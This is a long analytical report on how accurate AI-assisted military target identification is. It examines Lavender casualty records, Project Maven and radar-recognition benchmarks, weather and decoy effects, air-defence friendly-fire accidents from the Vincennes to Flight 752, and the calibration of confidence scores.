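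Records made after an attack can also hide the mistake of identifying someone as a fighter. According to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a summary of +972's reporting by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, the Israeli military recorded as a "terrorist" everyone whom its software had flagged and its strikes had killed. If this is true, those records can't be used to measure how often the software was wrong. If engineers trained the software on them, it would learn to flag more people like those it had wrongly flagged, though there is no public evidence that they have done so.

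Overall casualty figures don't measure Lavender's accuracy, because a strike can kill a correctly identified fighter along with ten civilians whom no software had flagged. The figures are also uncertain. Gaza's health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians. Israeli officials estimate that two to three civilians died for every fighter, which would make fighters 25% to 33% of the dead. Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025) reported a much lower share, 17% of 53,000 dead, from a classified Israeli database, but that figure could be too low if the database left out fighters whom Israel had not identified.

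Before attacking anyone on its list, an army could better estimate the list's error rate by auditing a random sample of the people on it, as DIA could do with its records of buildings. The investigators would need sources that the software had not used, and they would have to be free to answer "unknown". Suppose they examined 300 people and found 240 fighters, 30 civilians and 30 whose status they couldn't establish. The error rate in the sample would be 10% if all the unresolved people were fighters and 20% if none were, and the army should report that range instead of leaving those 30 people out.

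## How reliable is automatic recognition from sensors?

A sensor can show what is there now, unlike phone records and database entries, which describe the past. Automatic recognition software turns a sensor's measurements into a label such as "tank".

### From sensor to decision

A camera records reflected light, so it needs daylight and clear air. An infrared camera records heat and works at night, but a tank that has cooled to the temperature of the ground can be hard to pick out. Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture of the ground. It works through cloud and darkness, but the picture is made up of bright points and shadows and looks little like a photograph. A radio receiver like the Harpy's detects only objects that are transmitting.

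*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, divides the work into two stages. Detection finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification assigns each part a target type. If the object or the sensor is moving, tracking software then links the detections from one frame to the next. Tracking can fail when objects pass close together. If a lorry and a tank go behind the same barn, the software may attach the tank's track to the lorry when they reappear, and so label the lorry a tank.

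Finally, an autonomous weapon compares the result with its target profile, while a decision-support system compares it with what its users asked it to find.

Many published accuracy figures measure only classification. Researchers give the software a small image that already contains a vehicle and check whether it identifies the type correctly. These figures don't count vehicles that the detection stage would miss, so they can make a complete system look better than it is.

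### The detection threshold

The score threshold for detection determines how many targets the software misses and how many false positives it raises. Suppose a drone photographs an area with 50 tanks and several thousand other objects, such as sheds, rocks and tractors. These invented figures show what three thresholds might produce:

| Threshold | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False positives | Share of alerts that are right |
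|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 | 5 | 86% |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 50 | 44% |
| Low | 48 | 2 | 500 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds eight more tanks but adds 450 false positives, so fewer than 2% of the extra alerts are correct. Even lowering it from high to medium adds 45 false positives while finding ten more tanks. A commander who knows only that 44% of alerts at the medium threshold are correct will therefore trust the lowest-scoring of those alerts too much.

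Engineers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which is

2 × found / (2 × found + false positives + missed)

Here F1 is 0.71 at the high threshold, 0.57 at the medium one and 0.16 at the low one. F1 treats a missed target and a false positive as equally bad, which is a value judgement and a poor one for most uses of this software. A rescue team would accept many false alarms to find one more survivor, but an autonomous weapon that might mistakenly attack a tractor needs a much stricter threshold.

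### The figures for Project Maven

Published accuracy figures for Maven, which has been in use since 2017, are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project is less favorable. According to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

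Both figures could be correct. Software that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 90 false alarms has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These results are now old, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones.

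Manson's account of the war in Ukraine suggests why snow was such a problem. In a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in February 2022. American staff collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, says the software also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and that training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. By May the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267, according to Kraus. That figure does not show how many of the targets the software had identified correctly.

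Recognition on board a drone is harder. Manson says it has not been successful on the American drones she investigated, although algorithms derived from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Some people have told her this might be good enough in a war at sea, because if civilian ships have had time to leave an area, the software would only need to detect that something was there. The argument makes sense when nearly everything in the area is hostile, but software that can't tell ships apart can't check whether the civilians have left.

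### New places and new angles

Academic researchers publish more detail about their tests. For more than 25 years the main test of radar recognition has been MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that American researchers collected in the 1990s. Software now scores about 99% on it.

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder test at China's National University of Defense Technology, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They trained ten networks, programs that learn from examples, to identify the vehicle in each image. They then changed one condition at a time between training and testing. SARATR-X did best of the ten when conditions stayed the same.

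| What changed after training | Best of the ten networks | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Orientation of the radio waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Angle at which the radar looks down | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The networks performed a little worse in a new frequency band, but very badly in a new place or from a new viewing angle. The network that did best in new scenes had been seven points behind SARATR-X in familiar conditions, so an army that bought the best performer in familiar conditions would have chosen badly for a new front.

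The size of the drop should worry a buyer, but these percentages don't predict error rates on the battlefield. The networks had to tell 40 vehicle types apart, so confusing two models of car counted as a mistake, though it would hardly matter to someone looking for tanks.

Part of the explanation is that the networks had learned the background. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. The network still named the right vehicle type 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, presumably because images of the same type often showed the same ground. On MSTAR, where researchers have known about this weakness since 2004, the figure was 73%.

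When Shaya tested a network on complete images from new scenes, its accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. Removing the background from training and test images raised accuracy on new scenes only to 31%, so the background explains some of the drop but far from all of it. The study is a single-author preprint, but its code is public and the drop in new scenes agrees with Liu and colleagues' results.

Another of Shaya's experiments tested the effect of having training images from a given angle for some vehicle types but not others. When no type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network identified 22% of the test images correctly. Shaya then added images from the test angle for most types but not for a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9%, and the network mislabeled most of their images as types it had been trained on at that angle. An army is likely to have better images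 of enemy launchers than of local lorries. Shaya did not test that case, but if the effect carries over, the software would tend to label the lorries as launchers.

### Darkness, fog and snow

Weather affects radar much less than it affects cameras. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested how well software finds people in drone photographs when conditions get worse. They trained three detectors on two sets of clear daylight images made for search and rescue, fixed the thresholds, and then simulated rain, smoke, dust, darkness and other conditions.

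On one of the two sets, rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they had previously found. Cutting the light by about 95%, to the level of a dim dusk, made all three detectors miss everyone in both sets. Lower thresholds would not have prevented this, because a measure that does not depend on the threshold also fell sharply. The software also failed outside the simulation, finding only 2 of 759 people in 300 real night images. Extra training on milder darkness helped somewhat in the simulation but not on the real night images.

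A detector's performance is also hard to predict from how bad an image looks. Smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% of those in dust.

Both authors are at a high school, and their preprint concerns ordinary cameras, whereas an army would probably use infrared at night. They have released their code and results for others to check. Their most important observation, which applies to any sensor, is that a frame with no detections looks the same whether nobody is there or the software has missed someone. If the software fails, a weapon programmed to break off its attack when it detects civilians would lose that safeguard without anyone noticing.

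*YOLOatr* (2025) describes software that recognised targets in a military infrared dataset with up to 99.6% accuracy, at distances of up to 5,000 metres. Its developers did not compare accuracy with the rate of false alarms, so we can't tell from this figure how many ordinary vehicles the software would mistake for targets at that level of accuracy.

Results from real bad weather are less impressive. In *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), five methods for finding objects in drone images had mAP50 scores between 35.5 and 37.7 out of 100 on a dataset that includes haze, dense fog and snow. mAP50 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right, across many confidence thresholds. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites research which found that training on bad-weather images generally works better than trying to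 clean up an image first, though this training requires images collected in advance.

Field conditions also shorten the range of recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones in Ukraine can recognise targets at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, but at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Both figures improve on the earlier limit of 300 metres, though a longer range does not by itself mean fewer mistakes.

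### Deception

Bad weather causes errors by accident, but an enemy can find out when recognition fails and bring those conditions about.

Decoys cause false positives and camouflage causes missed targets. Additional Protocol I allows both as ruses of war. Small changes to an object or image, some hardly noticeable to a person, can also change how software labels it. False position signals can instead bring a weapon to the wrong place or attach the wrong coordinates to an object that the software has recognised correctly.

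Striking a dummy tank in an empty field mostly wastes a missile, but if the dummy is beside a row of houses, the strike endangers people. Camouflage can also harm civilians indirectly. If an army lowers its system's recognition threshold to find hidden launchers, the system may mistake more civilian objects for launchers.

CSIS says that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that it needs constant updates as the enemy's methods change. Combining different types of sensors should also help, because a dummy that looks real on camera may not give off the right heat. Adding an infrared sensor to a camera is therefore a better check than adding a second camera.

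Some systems keep learning after an army deploys them. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that an enemy could also distort the data these systems learn from, and tests done before deployment would then no longer describe the software in use.

### What a sensor cannot show

Even perfect recognition would leave some of the assumptions behind an attack unchecked. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in North Carolina in which software picked out a tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was decommissioned, which was fine for an exercise, but it shows that correctly identifying a vehicle as a tank may do little to establish whether it still has any military use.

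The gap between what sensors show and how something is used is wider for ordinary objects. A camera can show that a lorry has a canvas cover, but not whether it is carrying ammunition or flour. Infrared can show that a building is heated, but not whether soldiers or patients are inside. Repeated observation may provide clues, such as armed guards or children arriving each morning, but someone still has to infer the building's use from them.

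Surrender is even harder to recognise because it depends on a person's intention. Raised hands may be visible at close range, but a distant person can be only a few pixels across. Someone lying still might be wounded, hiding or taking aim. An infrared camera records heat instead of colour, so it can't show that a flag is white.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A small Russian drone of a type called Molniya killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded the drone had no human pilot.

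The investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in wreckage from this strike and others in the city, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted. It held images of the terrain, which would let a drone follow landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

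From this the investigators inferred that people chose the station and the software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The drone had no antenna, so an operator could not have steered it by radio, but according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, it could still have been flying a preset route. The Nvidia computer doesn't prove that the drone selected its own target either. According to an analyst cited by UNITED24 Media, Russian drones also use this model for terminal guidance, which steers a drone onto its target at the end of the flight. The code is the best evidence of target selection, if the officials have described it correctly, but it would only show what the software could recognise, not what it recognised that day.

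The point of impact doesn't show whether the drone had selected a propane tank or hadn't yet selected anything, because the drone crashed before it reached the tanks. It failed to get around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed Times reporters two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Other outlets, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), repeated the Times's findings, so their reports do not independently corroborate them.

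Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at military recruitment centres and at the pumps and propane tanks of petrol stations. If they are right, better recognition would not have prevented the strike on the station.

Ukraine could clear up some of the uncertainty by letting outside specialists examine the computers' contents and establish which drone each one came from. If the fatal drone's computer survived and recorded its last seconds, the data might show whether the software had chosen a target.

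## What do air-defence accidents show about automated identification?

Armed forces have relied on machines to identify targets quickly for longer in air defence than in any other field, because a crew may have only a minute to respond to an incoming missile. Recorded data like that in the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer has helped investigators with older cases. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, tapes from the ship's computers let investigators compare the crew's memories with the ship's measurements, second by second.

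Air-defence equipment can often work either as a decision-support system or as an autonomous weapon. People decided to fire in all the cases below, with one possible exception. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an American jet, and the public summary of the inquiry doesn't make clear whether a person or the software fired.

### What a transponder reply proves

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers automatically when it receives the right signal. In the military version, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or missile battery sends a coded signal towards an unknown aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder sends a code back. IFF has five modes, which can work alone or together, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Modes 1 and 2 are unencrypted military codes, civilian air traffic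 control also uses mode 3, and mode 4 is encrypted.

A correct mode 4 reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the secret key to send one. A mode 3 reply proves much less, since any aircraft can send one, including a fighter pretending to be an airliner.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) system can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't prove that it is hostile. The aircraft may be an airliner with no military codes, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder or the wrong cryptographic key. The equipment that sent the query may also be faulty.

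### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report. According to the tapes, the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly tracked the aircraft climbing inside a civilian air corridor and sending only a mode 3 code. But the crew told their captain it was an F-14 fighter, descending and speeding up towards them.

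The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's IFF reply. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the airliner, but the zone from which his console accepted replies stayed over the airport until he moved it by hand. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied with a mode 2 code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Aegis never attached this code to the airliner's track, but the operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit.

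The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. They began when the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. Fogarty suggested that the sailor who made them had mixed up altitude and range on his display, or that he had called out only the shrinking range, which his colleagues mistook for altitude. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the reports on the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing, but he said he had no reason to doubt the sailors.

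A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed the number to 4131 to match the one another ship was using. About three minutes later, a British warship gave the number 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes briefly selected that aircraft's track, which showed a speed of 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but one crew member remembered seeing 445. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone may still have looked up the old number.

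Other checks nearly worked. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but missed it, partly because of the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless.

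The ship also warned the airliner repeatedly by radio and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the emergency channel because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers. The pilot's silence, like a missing IFF reply, was only weak evidence that he was hostile.

Fogarty listed 16 grounds for the captain's decision. Several, such as an intelligence warning about the holiday weekend, would have applied to any aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas that morning. These grounds were good reasons to be alert, but they could not help distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

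Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because they had already designated the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, the head of Centcom, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal.

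If Crowe was right, the problem began before the airliner took off. American forces in the Gulf were under standing instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", until Crist ordered a correction. This reversed the legal presumption that doubtful cases are civilian, and left the airliner's crew to prove they were harmless when they did not know that anyone doubted it.

### Patriot and the allied aircraft

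Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, failed differently during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the software itself put aircraft in the wrong category.

The software classifies objects partly by how they fly. It compares features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent with the values expected of each kind of missile. If engineers allow a wider range of values, the software will recognise more types of missile, but it will also mistake more aircraft for missiles.

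On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew checked for an IFF reply, got none, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry found that the programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the battery had not loaded the mode 1 IFF codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure.

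When the crew checked IFF and found no reply, they were seeing evidence that the software had already counted as one reason to classify the Tornado as a missile. A second radar, or a headquarters that knew the Tornado was coming home, would have provided an independent check. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

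Waiting might also have helped, because the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about a minute to decide and was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article in The Cove, gives the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction as three minutes. The crew's training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms.

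The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed this shooting and two other incidents. In one, a Patriot battery shot down an American jet, apparently after classifying it as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. In the other, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the aircraft was responding to the battery mistakenly tracking it.

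The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and definitely or probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two aircraft shot by mistake were a tiny share of those flights, but they were two of the eleven objects (18%) that the board's summary describes Patriots firing at.

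A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of the coalition's 41,000 flights, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, so 98% of silent objects would have been friendly. Even if IFF had failed on only one flight in 1,000, there would have been 41 silent friendly flights, and 82% of silent objects would have been friendly.

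Flight behaviour helps to identify aircraft with IFF faults, but not always enough. If 1% of flights had an IFF fault and 1% independently looked like a missile at some point, both would happen on 1 flight in 10,000, or about four times in 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries monitoring the sky, a few such accidents were to be expected.

The board found that mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

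### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its forces were expecting retaliation.

According to a July 2020 report by Iran's civil aviation authority, the air-defence unit that shot down Flight PS752 had recently moved, and its crew had failed to realign their equipment with north. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the resulting error as 107 degrees; Iranian authorities later put it at 105. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast but would have appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

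The air-defence coordination centre had cleared the Ukrainian airliner for take-off. The operator reported an unknown target to his command but got no answer, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). Iran's investigators found that he then broke the rules by firing without approval. As at Kunduz, information that would have prevented the attack existed but did not reach the person about to fire.

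A misalignment of this kind shifts the displayed direction of every object by the same angle but leaves its distance, altitude and speed unchanged. The operator should therefore still have been able to see that the object was climbing like an airliner after take-off. A Canadian government team pointed out in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that Iran has not explained what steps the operator took to find out whether it was a civilian aircraft.

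The Canadian team also doubted that such a large error could have gone unnoticed. FlightGlobal reports that four flights left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the unit had moved. If the unit's radar was on, each flight would have appeared in the wrong place, and comparing just one with the airport's departures would have exposed the error. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 departed. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian team's report, says missile experts told the team that the error would have been harder to notice if standby meant the radar was off. Iran has not provided evidence that would settle the matter.

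The Canadian team concluded that Iran's account focused on the operator and left out his commanders' failures. That criticism is fair even if everything Iran said about the operator is true. Commanders who expect crews to move in the dark and then tell airliners from missiles should not rely on each crew to find its own alignment error.

### The Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was helping to protect in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second American jet but missed.

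The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles, at a time when Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. The investigators found that the captain had a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship and that his control-room team did not help him regain it. They also criticised the lack of joint training with the rest of the carrier group and said that people on the cruiser had not challenged the mistake forcefully enough. Aegis had improved a great deal since 1988, but the captain still depended on other people to tell him what it showed.

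On 2 March 2026, during Iranian attacks in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command called the shootdown an apparent friendly-fire incident and said Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as lost to friendly fire.

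Neither source explains the misidentification. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same reporting, reports that Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If these accounts are right, the failure may have had little to do with automated identification. No official finding on the cause appears to be public, so the incident is not in the table below.

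| Case | What the system reported | What the crew believed | False premise | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, plus a stray military code on one console | An F-14 was descending to attack | The aircraft's identity and behaviour | Comparing spoken reports with the console |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply | A missile was attacking the battery | The aircraft's identity | Another source for the air picture, or a short wait |
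| Flight 752, 2020 | An object approaching from the southwest | A hostile aircraft or missile was coming | The direction of approach, and so the identity | Testing the alignment against a known flight, and an answer from command |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Tracks of American jets | Anti-ship missiles were coming | The jets' identity | A forceful challenge from colleagues |

### What carries over to newer systems

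The inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot accidents support opposite views of human control. Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data, whereas the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to rely less on their software. Both were probably right, because human control helps only when the person has information that the machine lacks, and on the Vincennes the machine had the better information.

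The missile symbol on the Patriot crew's screen did not show how weak the evidence behind it was, and the label "suspected operative" can have the same flaw. Users of newer systems need to know what produced a label before they look for confirmation, or they may count the same evidence twice.

Another practice worth copying is testing a system against something already known. An airliner flying on schedule can reveal that a radar is misaligned, and a hospital at a well-established address could reveal a similar error in a targeting database or a drone's navigation. Such a test takes little effort and can expose a fault that affects every target, which reviewers who examine targets one by one may miss.

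Some lessons from these accidents don't apply to planned attacks on buildings, because a ship's captain who waits too long may lose the ship, while planners can usually wait another day. In the formula given earlier, a captain who expected an attack to kill as many sailors as a possible airliner had passengers would set *B* equal to *C*, and could justify firing if the probability that the aircraft was hostile was just above 50%. Planners who apply that threshold to a building that threatens nobody accept the risk of a mistake without the captain's justification of protecting lives.

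Aircraft are also easier to identify than most things on the ground. They have transponders, flight plans and air corridors, and physics limits how they can move. A lorry or a house has none of these, so a system that identifies them starts with less evidence than the Patriot crew had.

The software has changed too. Engineers could read Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile and tighten them after the Tornado was lost. Image-recognition software learns its criteria from examples, so engineers can't simply look up and correct the rule that made it mistake a lorry for a launcher. They have to retrain it, then test whether the mistake has gone and whether new ones have appeared.

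These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate for newer weapons, because inquiries examine accidents, not a random sample of identifications. But when a crew shoots down an airliner or an allied jet, the aircraft's identity is soon beyond dispute, while the status of a man killed as a suspected fighter is often much harder to settle.

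## Can recognition software tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Newer recognition software can attach a confidence score to a label, such as "launcher, 95%", which the missile symbol on the Patriot crew's screen did not have. An autonomous weapon can use this score to determine whether to attack, and a decision-support system can use it to rank the alerts it shows a person. Both uses depend on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

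### What a confidence score means

A recognition network gives a raw score to each label it was trained to recognize. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages compare the labels with one another, but they don't measure whether the object fits any of them. The formula also doesn't ensure that the percentages match how often the network is right.

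Suppose the software makes 1,000 detections at 95% confidence and 850 of them are right. It is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a right one is good, the formula given earlier requires a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. The overconfidence would then change the decision, because the reported 95% is above the threshold but the actual 85% is below it.

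Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Testers sort the detections into bins by stated confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of detections in a bin, *N* is the total, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose the same test includes 1,000 detections at 60% confidence, of which 700 are right. That bin is 10 points off in the other direction, so the ECE is 10 points, even though average confidence and average accuracy are both 77.5%.

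Scores with a low ECE are not necessarily useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can be well calibrated just by giving every input the base rate as its score. In the earlier example, 95 of 293 launcher alerts were right, so software that marked every alert "32%" would have an ECE near zero but would not help anyone choose between them. ECE also leaves out objects the software missed, because they have no score. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which tested the detection of people in infrared drone images, found that the measured error depends heavily on whether researchers average over images or over detections.

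Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of objects. The imaginary launcher software was right in 98% of its alerts in an area where half the vehicles were launchers, but in only 32% in an area where 1% were. If engineers calibrated it in the first area and an army then used it in the second, only about a third of the alerts marked "98%" would be right, even though the software would recognise each vehicle as well as before.

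### Recalibration

The usual way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, *T*, before softmax. Engineers choose *T* using labeled images. With two labels, a *T* of 1.7 turns 95% into 85%, which would correct the first bin in the example. But it would turn 60% into 56%, further from the true 70%.

Temperature scaling rescales the confidence scores without adding any information about the image. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that it "cannot create discriminative signal where none exists". With two labels, the alerts also stay in the same order when ranked by confidence.

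Lehmann and colleagues tested it on aerial and satellite images. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 image networks, eight of which had been trained on such images. They chose *T* using 400 clear images from each of four datasets, then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity.

On clear images the networks were right 84% of the time, with an average ECE of less than 4 points. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. The ECE of the networks trained on overhead images rose to 40.0 points, and temperature scaling left it at 40.3. The networks trained on everyday photographs had a lower ECE, but scaling did not reduce it either (24.1 points before, 25.1 after). Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence.

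The networks' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud. The correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so an army could not have avoided this problem by buying the network that was best calibrated in good weather. Buyers would also struggle to find calibration figures, because Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on such models and none reported them. The researchers simulated the clouds, though, and did not retrain the networks themselves, which might have changed the results.

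The researchers also tried a different kind of classifier, designed to express uncertainty. It roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. The classifier may simply have been more cautious on all images.

### Agreement among several models

Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their answers. Engineers call the group an ensemble and treat disagreement among its networks as a sign of doubt. If three networks are each wrong on 10% of images and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same images, the majority will still be wrong on 10%.

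*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) describes a test involving researchers from the US Air Force's laboratory. The team trained networks to name ten types of target in radar images and to reject everything else. The training images came from a simulator, with up to 250 real ones added. The test images were all real, and some showed types that were missing from the training set.

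| Measure | Real training images | One network | 25 networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known targets named correctly | None | 43% | 35% |
| Known targets named correctly | 250 | 86% | 92% |
| Telling known from unknown | None | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Telling known from unknown | 250 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

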